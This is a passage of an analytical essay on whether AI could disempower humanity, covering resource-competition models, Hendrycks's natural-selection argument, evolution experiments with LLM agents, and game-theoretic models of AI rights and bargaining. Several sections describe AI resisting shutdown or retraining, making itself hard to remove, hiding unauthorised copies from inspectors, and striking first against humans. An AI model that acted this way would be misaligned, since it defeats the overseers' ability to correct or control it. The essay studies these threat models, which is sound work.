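Such estimates measure who does the work, which is only loosely related to who directs it. An agent could complete every task it received without choosing what to research. It could also direct much of a laboratory while people still did half the work, if they routinely took up the projects it suggested. To measure direction, a company would need to record who proposed each project, who approved it, and how often someone changed or stopped it. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, which is some evidence that people still had to supply this kind of judgment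 in late 2026.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* found experts split over how much control people will keep over essential decisions. The experts agreed that companies and governments will extend AI's role in daily life in useful ways, but many worried that people will become less able to control their own choices.

Researchers disagree about what counts as disempowerment. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. Bales treats extinction as a separate subject. Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered if they have lost their share of influence, even if they live well. Bales leaves open whether a prosperous humanity confined to Earth would count, partly because people who don't think such a future is bad will be reluctant to call it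 disempowerment.

Differences in how people define disempowerment can matter more than differences in their forecasts. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5%, of survival in poverty under AI at 10%, and of a comfortable life without influence at 25%. The researcher could put the probability of disempowerment at 10%, 15%, 35% or 40%, depending on whether the term covers extinction and a comfortable life without influence. Surveys would be easier to compare if they asked about each outcome separately.

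## Competition between human and machine populations for resources

Humans who lived comfortably but had no influence would still need food, land and energy, and machines would need some of the same things. Two populations compete for resources when one uses up what the other needs. Rivalry doesn't require this, since two chess players are rivals but neither uses up anything the other needs. War doesn't require it either, because armies can fight over religion or honour when there is plenty for everyone.

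Most of what people call AI competition is between groups of humans. When a company buys robots to keep up with a rival, or two countries race to build the best model, people are competing and the machines are their equipment. Such a race can still lead humans and machines to compete for resources, since both sides build data centres that need electricity. A simple test of whether they compete for a resource is whether people would have more of it if all the machines vanished. People would have more electricity, so humans and machines compete for it, even if losing the machines' work would hurt people far more than the extra electricity would help them.

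### A model of two populations

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − (H + αM) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M · M · (1 − (M + βH) / K_M)

H and M are the sizes of the human and machine populations, and dH/dt and dM/dt are their rates of change over time t. r_H and r_M are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. The carrying capacities, K_H and K_M, are the largest human and machine populations that could last if the other were absent. Each machine unit displaces α human units, and each human unit displaces β machine units.

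The two populations can coexist stably if each limits itself more than it limits the other. An extra machine unit takes up 1/K_M of the machines' room to grow and α/K_H of the humans' room. The first fraction must be larger, so α must be below K_H/K_M. By the same reasoning applied to an extra human, β must be below K_M/K_H.

In an invented example of the model, humans can reach 10 units and machines 1,000, and each human unit displaces one machine unit.

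| Human units displaced by each machine unit | Humans in the long run | Machines in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | About 5 | About 995 |
| 0 | 10 | 990 |

Machines can take up all the room humans have if the competition coefficient is above 0.01. At 0.05, 200 machine units are enough to do so, and the machine population keeps growing well past that number. At 0.005, even 1,000 machine units take up only half the room.

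The condition for coexistence doesn't depend on growth rates. Machines that multiply faster only reach the same end state sooner. The machines' carrying capacity matters much more. If it doubled to 2,000, humans would die out even at a displacement of 0.005. A stable coexistence could therefore end because machines found ways to sustain a larger population, even if they treated people no differently.

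### Overlap, hostility and property

The equations have no term for hostility. In the model, a machine that is indifferent to people but needs their farmland displaces more of them than one that dislikes people but runs on sunlight in deep space. Similarly, Hendrycks points out that most humans don't want to harm gorillas, yet gorillas risk extinction because their needs conflict with human goals. Hostility could still matter outside the model, since a hostile machine might attack people whose resources it didn't need.

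The model also leaves out law, treating resources as open to whoever can use them, whereas the operator of a data centre has to buy or rent its land. If a law permanently reserved enough land and energy for four human units, humans would settle at four units instead of zero at a displacement of 0.05. Ordinary private property protects people less reliably, because owners can sell and some people own nothing. People without property would depend on wages, which may buy less and less land. A government could also limit the total amount of computing, which would directly lower the machines' carrying capacity.

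Finally, the model assumes that machines only take resources from people. Machines that improved crops or power stations would raise the human carrying capacity. In the example with a displacement of 0.05, humans would survive if that capacity rose from 10 units to more than 50.

### Where needs overlap now

Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that both humans and machines need. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. The share in 2026 is probably higher, but still small. Competition can nevertheless be strong within a region. If a region can generate 1,000 megawatts and already uses 900, a new 200-megawatt data centre leaves it 100 megawatts short. People can build more power stations, so machines' use of electricity need not reduce the supply for humans for long.

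Water is hard to move, so competition for it is mostly local. Some data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day, enough for 24,000 people using 150 litres each. Dry cooling would use almost no water but more electricity.

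Machines need land mainly for their power supply, because the buildings that house them are small. A solar farm that produces an average of 10 watts per square metre over the year would have to cover 10 square kilometres to power the same 100-megawatt site. In a desert it would displace hardly any people, but on good farmland it would reduce food production. A nuclear or gas-fired station would need far less land.

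Human and machine needs overlap most widely in capital, because money can pay for almost anything. Savings that finance a data centre can't also finance houses. But people still own the data centres and expect a return, and the machines do most of their work for human customers. So for now, someone who loses a grid connection to a data centre is mainly losing it to other people. That would change if machines came to use resources chiefly to spread themselves, as Hendrycks expects natural selection to make them do.

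### Hendrycks's argument

The argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* has seven steps:

1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others, so natural selection will act on them.
4. Competition between firms and between states will weaken human efforts to decide which traits spread.
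5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the exceptions are unlikely to protect humans.
6. AI will become far more capable than humans.
7. The most influential AI agents will therefore be selfish, and humans could become a displaced, second-class species.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects variation because an army, a company and a private user want different things from an agent. New models resemble earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse data and designs that worked before. To illustrate the third condition, suppose one AI is easy to switch off and another is so tightly built into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first kind more often, so the second kind will become more common.

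The evidence for the fourth step comes from the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which are more capable but much harder to understand.

In the fifth step, Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Animals mostly help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who can return the help. AI agents' relatives would be other AI agents, and humans would have little to offer them in return. Hendrycks supports the sixth step by noting that processors run at least a million times faster than neurons. At that ratio, one second for a person would be equivalent to 11 days for a machine.

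This definition of selfishness makes the fifth step easier to accept and the conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human, and plenty of useful software would meet that definition. The conclusion is alarming only if selection also favours agents that resist being switched off or take what people need to live, which depends on who does the selecting.

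### Evidence on whether AI evolves

AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems did so without an explicit prompt, and others in which the systems broke into computers to install their copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For AI systems to evolve, their copies would also have to vary.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a system that comes closer. A leading language model wrote a "genome", the code for a much smaller language model that could reproduce itself with heritable variation. The researchers had not yet observed selection, partly because the original copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so they built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve in a population. They also needed mutations that would change it gradually instead of breaking it, which is hard to achieve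 in ordinary program code. Farmer and Belin had seen the same obstacle in computer viruses.

An experiment with simulated markets met all three conditions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. In a third, neutral version of the experiment, they removed and copied agents at random.

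Agents therefore broke even by getting four answers in five right in the first market, or by writing no more than 100 tokens in the second. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
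| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The important result is the fall to 10%. This model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones, although nobody rewarded errors. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them the rules or how they were doing.

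The rise to 94% is weaker evidence of selection because accuracy also rose under random replacement. The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewording a prompt tends to make it more thorough. Pilgrim and colleagues still found significantly higher accuracy in the market with fines than under random replacement.

The experiment also answers part of the objection in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that a single model can't generate variants of itself. The population evolved through changes to its prompts while the model's weights stayed fixed. An AI lineage can thus evolve through whatever people copy and adjust around the model. But the researchers set the rules for removing and copying agents and told the model to reword the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would evolve without human intervention.

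AI development also differs from biological evolution in where improvements come from. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper to Lo and Zhao's model, distinguishes selection among existing variants from the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin described. It adds a third process, in which agents decide how much effort to put into searching for improvements. The second and third processes both make change less blind than it is under natural selection.

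### Breeding or evolution in the wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. A population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

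Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection, arguing that developers aren't free to breed AI for gentleness if they must choose the most competitive system or lose the market. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, because competition drives developers' choices.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power became safer because customers and regulators punished accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its workings are more obscure, but point out that breeders produced tame animals without knowing about DNA.

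The comparison with airlines holds where buyers can see the harm and suffer from it themselves. A plane crash is obvious and kills customers. An AI that wins contracts by misleading a third party, or that uses up a town's water, may suit its buyer well. Selection by buyers therefore seems closest to what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals without planning the breed that results. The token market worked this way, since people chose its rule but it produced agents that no customer who wanted correct answers would have chosen.

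Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests.

Breeding AI for intelligence may also weaken the breeder's control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to manage, whereas selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people. It also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If inspectors deleted 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies but only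 90% of those that are good at hiding, the hiders would survive ten times as often. Starting as one copy in a thousand, they would make up about half the population after three rounds if all survivors multiplied equally.

Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must create scheming agents. It is less effective against the inspection example, in which copies can differ by accident and those that hide need no motive. But the example assumes that unauthorised copies are already multiplying. Boudry and Friederich would count such copies as feral under their own definition, and they agree that feral AI could be very dangerous.

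If AI systems escaped human breeders, they wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly, because advanced AI might plan its own successors. That would remove one reason to expect animal-like selfishness, but the AI would choose successors by its own criteria, which might not include human needs. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) also mentions a separate argument, that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so intelligent systems may acquire it without evolving. Boudry considers this argument more contested than the Darwinian one.

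The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long people will keep control of copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend controlling replication and treating model variants as genetic material, according to their paper's abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities. The market experiment supports this, because everything that evolved there was outside the model. In late 2026, people still decide which major AI systems get built and how much electricity they receive, so the machines' share of resources depends mainly on human choices. Those choices can shape AI unintentionally, and a company that looks only at cost per answer is already selecting for other traits as well.

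## Whether machines that depend on people would benefit them

Machines may compete with people for resources, but for now they also need people, and Butler conjectured that this need would make them kind. Lo and Zhao model this conjecture mathematically by comparing AI lineages that use some of their resources to help people with lineages that use none. They find that a lineage that helps people outgrows its rivals only if people help it more than they help the others, so needing people does not by itself favour lineages that help them.

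### Shared failures and selective repair

The model's unit of AI is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large system counts as many instances. Time is divided into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting about three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance either serves people, which reduces its own replication, or is self-directed and only replicates. Maintaining infrastructure is one example of serving people.

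Instances of one lineage share weights, data and often hardware, so a single fault can disable them all. Lo and Zhao call such an event a shock. It could be a flaw in the weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Many instances then continue only if people repair them, and people may begin with those that have served them well, as the engineers did with the hospital's appointment system. Serving people therefore works like insurance for the machines, which put in effort in every ordinary cycle and may be repaired sooner after a shock.

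An invented example shows when repair by people makes up for slower growth. Three lineages of machines start with 1,000 instances each. In an ordinary cycle, each self-directed instance becomes 1.5 instances on average, and each instance that serves people becomes 1.2. After a shock, people repair 98% of the serving instances and 2% of the self-directed ones.

| Share that serves | After one ordinary cycle | After one shock | After nine ordinary cycles and one shock |
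|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 20 | About 770 |
| 48% | 1,356 | 481 | About 7,450 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 980 | About 5,060 |

The lineage that never serves grows fastest in an ordinary cycle. Even if one cycle in ten brings a shock, it has the highest average growth per cycle, at 35% against 27% for the mixed lineage. But growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so after a shock destroys 98% of its instances, it has to grow fiftyfold to recover. The mixed lineage ends up almost ten times as large. Over many cycles, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth.

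### Shared benefits and targeted help

Suppose a lineage of machines runs a public health service that keeps engineers healthy, and the engineers then repair more machines of every kind. The lineage uses a fifth of its resources for this in each cycle, while rivals that contribute nothing get the same repairs. In every ordinary cycle its size relative to a rival's falls by a fifth, so after ten such cycles it is about a tenth of the size of a rival that started at the same size. Selection would therefore remove the service even if it were essential to AI as a whole.

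Help aimed at the instances that serve has a different effect, because rivals can't get it without serving too. In Lo and Zhao's model, people help a serving instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is one half, people help both kinds equally and selection favours providing no service. If s is 1, they help only the instances that serve.

People can also reward service in ordinary cycles, with money, data or hardware. If the reward covers the cost of serving, selection favours lineages that always serve. With a cost of 20% and s at 0.98, a reward worth about 21% of an instance's ordinary output is enough. Lo and Zhao focus on the harder case, in which people repair AI after shocks but give no ordinary rewards.

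### The share of service that selection favours

Without ordinary rewards, and with s above one half, the fastest-growing lineage serves people with this share of its instances:

f* = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/r − (1−p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f* | Share of instances that serve people in the fastest-growing lineage |
| p | Probability of a shock in any one cycle |
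| c | Fraction of an instance's ordinary output that service costs |
| s | Probability that people repair a serving instance after a shock |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between the chances of repair for serving and self-directed instances |
| hH | Extra successors an instance has after a shock if people repair it |
| hA | Successors an instance has after a shock without human help |

The term p/c is the value of service as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and lower when the premium is high. The next term subtracts the repairs that people mistakenly give to instances that never served them, and the last subtracts the repairs AI can make itself.

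If p = 0.10, c = 0.20 and s = 0.98, then r = 0.96. The insurance term is 0.50 and mistaken repairs subtract about 0.02, so selection favours a share of about 0.48 if AI can't repair itself. Each increase of 0.1 in hA/hH lowers the favoured share by about 0.09. In Lo and Zhao's simulation with these values, people need a share above 0.32 to survive once AI is very abundant. The favoured share falls below 0.32 when hA/hH exceeds about 0.17, and reaches zero at about 0.51.

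Service can therefore fail while AI still depends on people. This happens once AI's own repair capacity exceeds about a sixth of people's. Between a sixth and a half, selection still favours some service, so people might see helpful machines all around them even though the total service was too small to sustain the human population.

Human judgment also has to be good. With the same p and c and no self-repair, people must set s above about 0.74 to get any service and above about 0.86 to get a share of 0.32. Even at 0.74, they help a serving instance nearly three times as often as a self-directed one.

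### How service erodes

A lineage can use its output to maintain its own backups instead of serving humans in return for repair. In the example, if hH is 1, service uses 0.20 of an instance's ordinary output and brings 0.96 extra successors after a shock, or 4.8 per unit of output. Selection favours service alone if backups bring fewer than 4.8 per unit, and backups alone if they bring more. A small engineering improvement could therefore end service abruptly, whereas self-repair that uses no output reduces it gradually.

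Service can also disappear without any new technology, because a growing AI population spreads human help more thinly. Suppose a fixed number of engineers do the repairs and hA/hH starts at 0.05. Each time the AI population doubles, the repair capacity per instance halves, so the ratio doubles. After two doublings the ratio is 0.20 and the favoured share is too low for human survival. After four it is 0.80 and the share is zero. The loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise shocks cut the AI population back, and service can return. This dilution applies to engineers' time but not to software patches, since one patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.

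People may also stop choosing which AI systems to help. Checking how a system has behaved takes effort, and good AI behaviour also benefits people who never check. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two heritable types. If both benefit equally, selection eliminates the careful ones because they spend extra effort. Even if careful people get some private benefit, there must be enough of them for selection to favour service. In the example, if careful people have an s of 0.98 and careless ones help at random, about half of all people must be careful before selection favours any service, and about three quarters before the share reaches 0.32.

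This last kind of erosion looks the easiest to prevent. Societies often pay for work that no individual would do alone, such as food inspection. A government could likewise employ people to decide which AI systems get repaired first, so prevention would not depend on careful people having more children.

People could also directly control which systems anyone may copy. But if they judge the systems imperfectly, very heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to serve people or that evade the control. If such controls do get systems to serve people, that service declines after the controls end unless something else still rewards it.

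### When both populations need each other

Full dependence protects people in one way. In Lo and Zhao's model, if AI can't repair itself at all and human repair capacity shrinks to nothing as the human population does, AI can't drive that population to zero. In one of their simulations, with s at 0.80 and a resulting share of 0.20, AI multiplies and the human population falls. Fewer people can then make repairs, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people shrinks, they recover, and the cycle repeats.

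The result gives some support to Butler's view, but not to the idea that machines would be kind to people. It rules out a steady decline to extinction but sets no minimum for the human population, so humanity could survive such cycles even if most people died in them.

If AI can repair itself, either population can prevail. In another simulation, human repair capacity grows with the human population. With the values above, that capacity has to reach about six times AI's own before selection favours enough service. It starts below that level, but the human population still grows because AI is not yet abundant enough to do people much harm. People prevail if their repair capacity reaches the required level before AI becomes abundant. After that, growth in the human population and growth in service reinforce each other.

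Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the shocks. Humans prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation in one run that people won, whereas in one that they lost, it suffered a single shock and multiplied too fast. Early failures of AI helped people by giving them time. Lo and Zhao chose the settings for illustration, so the 52% isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

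People face a similar insurance problem. They can keep skills that don't depend on AI, which puts them at a disadvantage while AI works, or rely on AI and do better until it fails. In the matching model for people, selection favours an independent share equal to the chance of such a failure in one human generation, divided by the disadvantage of staying independent. If the chance is 10% and the disadvantage is 30%, a third of people stay independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance drops to 3%, only a tenth do. The calculation assumes that dependent people leave no descendants after a failure, though most outages would do far less harm. Still, the result fits the earlier point that firms can save money by letting such skills lapse.

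### What the model assumes

Instances in the model have only two kinds of behaviour: service, which always helps people and slows replication, and self-direction, which always harms people and speeds replication. Much present AI fits neither description. A coding assistant earns money for its maker by being useful, and the money pays for more copies, so serving people speeds its replication. The model would count this as an ordinary reward, so the case without rewards looks too pessimistic for AI that people pay for. But people may also pay for AI that they like but that doesn't help them, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggested.

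The model also includes only two fixed behaviours, so it leaves out strategies that selection might favour more than either. A lineage of machines could make itself hard to remove, as in Hendrycks's example, so that people repaired it first whether or not it served them. It could also serve only the few people who control repairs, which the model can't represent because it treats humanity as a single population that benefits or suffers together.

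The assumed effects on human growth matter even more because they determine the survival threshold. Human growth in the model equals a natural rate plus the effect of AI, which gets stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that effect has no upper limit, at least a third of instances must serve when service does twice as much good as self-direction does harm, and at least half must serve when the good and harm are equal. Lo and Zhao chose these effects rather than deriving them from an account of food, wages or land, and nobody has measured them. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people live, since birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer.

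Lo and Zhao tested how much their result depends on the model's settings by drawing 400,000 random combinations, assuming no ordinary rewards and no self-repair. The favoured share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4% of them. A reward worth 20% of ordinary output raised that to 36.4%. Making shocks more frequent, judgment more accurate, service cheaper and the required share lower, all at once, raised it to 99.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the settings. Lo and Zhao could not estimate the chance of a shock from data, because no record exists of failures that disable a whole lineage.

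The main formula assumes that copies of one model choose independently, but they may act alike. If all instances of a lineage must do the same thing in each cycle, either all of them serve people or none do. With the values used above, selection favours complete service until hA/hH reaches about 0.13, and none after that. People would get more from very dependent AI than the main formula implies, but would lose all service at a lower hA/hH.

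The results describe where selection leads but not how soon. In three of Lo and Zhao's examples, a population that human control had made more helpful took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to its long-run behaviour. That is at least 300 years, during which people could change the rules many times. The slow pace could also mislead them, since AI might look safely helpful for generations while the share of service fell.

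### A model with mutual benefit built in

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* starts from mutual benefit and examines when it is stable. In its model, each person and each AI system has lists of what it needs and what it supplies, such as data, energy, maintenance or information. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well a person and an AI system match, by averaging how far each supplies what the other needs. When a well-matched pair interact often, they improve each other's condition.

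Because of the averaging, the score can't show what happens when AI stops needing people, which is the problem Lo and Zhao study. If an AI system gives a person everything they need and gets nothing it needs in return, the pair still scores about 0.5, and the equations treat the relationship as good for both.

In the model, coexistence settles into one stable state if the forces that limit growth and conflict, including governance, are stronger than the benefits that people and AI give each other. Too much mutual benefit can destabilise coexistence because each side's growth feeds the other's. In a simplified simulation with 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7.0% to a stable relation with little benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. The 52.5% is a share of starting points on a grid, while Lo and Zhao's 52%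 is a share of random histories from a single start, so the similarity is a coincidence.

Removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.352 by preventing AI from developing. Governance plausibly helps up to a point, but the simulation is weak evidence for this because its equations already define governance as something that reduces conflict and restrains AI. Lo and Zhao's model is more informative on this question because service has to survive competition from lineages that don't provide it.

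### Trade backed by legal rights

Ordinary rewards could make serving people worthwhile for an AI system even without shocks, but the system can't rely on those rewards if its owner may take back whatever it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, in order to protect people from AI whose goals differ from theirs. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't require AI to be conscious.

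Without such rights, they argue, both sides would have reason to strike first. A company would want to shut down or retrain an AI system with the wrong goals, and the system could pursue its goals only by preventing this. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

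People and AI would each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Giving AI a right not to be shut down is a fragile solution, because people lose whatever AI gains from it and might withdraw it later. A treaty against attacking would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

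Courts can enforce small deals, though. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each deal earns both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner.

Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Mutual attack therefore remains stable, and peace depends on each side trusting the other to prefer trade. The figure of 1,667 deals also depends on valuing distant deals as much as immediate ones. If trade has a constant chance of breaking down after each deal, peace is worth more than 5,000 only when that chance is below about 0.06%. With one deal a day, the risk of breakdown could be as high as about 20% a year, which seems achievable. With one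 deal a year, each side would have to be almost certain that trade would continue. Larger gains from each deal would make a higher risk acceptable.

In Lo and Zhao's terms, contracts would work like ordinary rewards and could favour complete service. But AI that owned its earnings could spend them on backups, reducing its need for people, which is what made it willing to trade. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AI at roughly human level, and accept that far more powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans". They think comparative advantage could postpone that point for a long time, though it doesn't guarantee people a living.

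### Bargaining when AI no longer needs people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that no kind of exchange can protect people once AI no longer needs them. In his model, humans and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to maintain its own output, so the largest share it will agree to give them equals the fraction of output it would lose without them.

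Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. A deal can benefit both sides as long as AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without people. If it would lose only a fifth, people can get their quarter only by threatening damage worth more than another twentieth of its output. AI would then do better if people did not exist, so the relationship is no longer a mutualism.

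Economic growth helps people in this model. If resources became ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth as much, so a much weaker dependence would give an AI reason to provide it. But a fully independent AI that didn't care about people would still lose something by giving them any share at all.

People may not be better off even if AI strongly needs them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, because AI might by then control much of the land and energy. A dependent AI with enough bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working. This doesn't contradict Lo and Zhao's result about full dependence, which concerns survival rather than living standards.

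Mohseni supports the argument with a case from biology. Most complex cells rely on mitochondria for energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a process that made them unnecessary. This shows that a very old partnership can end when one partner acquires a substitute for the other, but it doesn't show that AI will acquire a substitute for people.

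Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people kept appearing, exchange could keep benefiting both sides. He also agrees that independent AI might leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had, so the danger depends on competition for resources, which can exist even when neither side needs the other. If AI's goals could be fully satisfied with limited resources, even modest care for people might keep them well off.

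As long as AI needs people, whoever controls something it can't get elsewhere has the advantage. If AI can buy the same work from several groups, they undercut one another until none of them gains from the exchange. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well almost until AI became independent. Everyone else's welfare would depend on how that group treated them.

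## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

People and machines that trade services remain separate parties, and either can leave for a better arrangement, which the parts of a single organism can't do. In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which describes how independent units become parts of a larger one. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They added that units that once replicated independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. Their original list included the step from primate to human societies through language. Critics objected that people did not become parts of a higher-level individual then, and the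 theory now focuses on cases where units did, such as cells in bodies.

Absorption in this sense has two requirements for humans and AI. First, combinations of people and AI must meet Lewontin's conditions as wholes, by varying, reproducing and passing on their traits. Second, the people and AI systems inside them must have lost the ability to reproduce alone. Meeting the first requirement begins a transition, and meeting both completes it.

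Mutual dependence meets neither condition. Maize can hardly scatter its seed without people, and millions of people live on maize. But any farmer can plant any seed, and farmers have children whether or not the crop does well. An evolutionary transition also needn't include everyone. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler forms of life continue alongside complex ones, as bacteria do today.

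### Related and unrelated partners

Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as the cells of a body, which all descend from one fertilised egg. Because the parts are so alike, offspring easily resemble their parents, but the group needs a way to reproduce as a whole. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, and a union of humans and AI would be of this kind. In egalitarian transitions, each partner can already reproduce, so the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together, generation after generation.

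The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers a fraternal transition among humans almost impossible. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he notes that one society can replace another, much as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but that societies, unlike beehives, don't produce daughter societies that resemble them. A state could try to force such a transition by assigning people to groups, forbidding them to have children with outsiders, and splitting each successful group in two. Individuals would still gain by breaking these rules, so the arrangement would probably last only as long as the state enforced it.

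### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

In the best-studied egalitarian transition, a bacterium joined an archaeon, and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells. The host gained energy and the bacterium gained shelter and food, though biologists still dispute what the two first exchanged.

Most of the bacterium's genes then disappeared or moved to the nucleus. A human mitochondrion keeps 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. The nucleus holds the genes for more than a thousand other proteins that mitochondria use. These proteins include most parts of the machinery that releases energy and all the proteins in the mitochondrion's ribosomes, which build the 13 proteins it still codes for. Some of the genes in the nucleus for mitochondrial proteins came from the bacterium and others from the host. Rainey (2023) describes the mitochondrion as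 essentially subservient to the cell, although it keeps its own genome and its ability to replicate.

It therefore makes sense to say that the archaeon absorbed the bacterium. The nucleus descends from the archaeal partner, and its genes determine what mitochondria are made of and when they divide. Mitochondria have no comparable control over the nucleus, even though a cell may contain hundreds of them and they supply most of its energy. The origin of the genes doesn't settle which partner has control either, because many genes in the nucleus came from bacteria but now serve the whole cell. For a union of humans and AI, the question is likewise which part controls how the other is made and how it reproduces.

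### Devices that children inherit

Rainey (2023) argues that an evolutionary transition between humans and AI could begin with a simple law requiring everyone to have an AI device and the contents of a parent's device to be copied onto a new one for each child. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, as humans already do, so natural selection could act on the pairs. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the devices.

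The law would be a scaffold, meaning an outside arrangement that makes separate things reproduce as a unit before they can do so on their own. In the paper's experiment on how this works, researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and started two new ones from each, using about 100 cells every time. When they chose the 30 at random, the green cells, which grew faster, took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an even mixture, both kinds survived.

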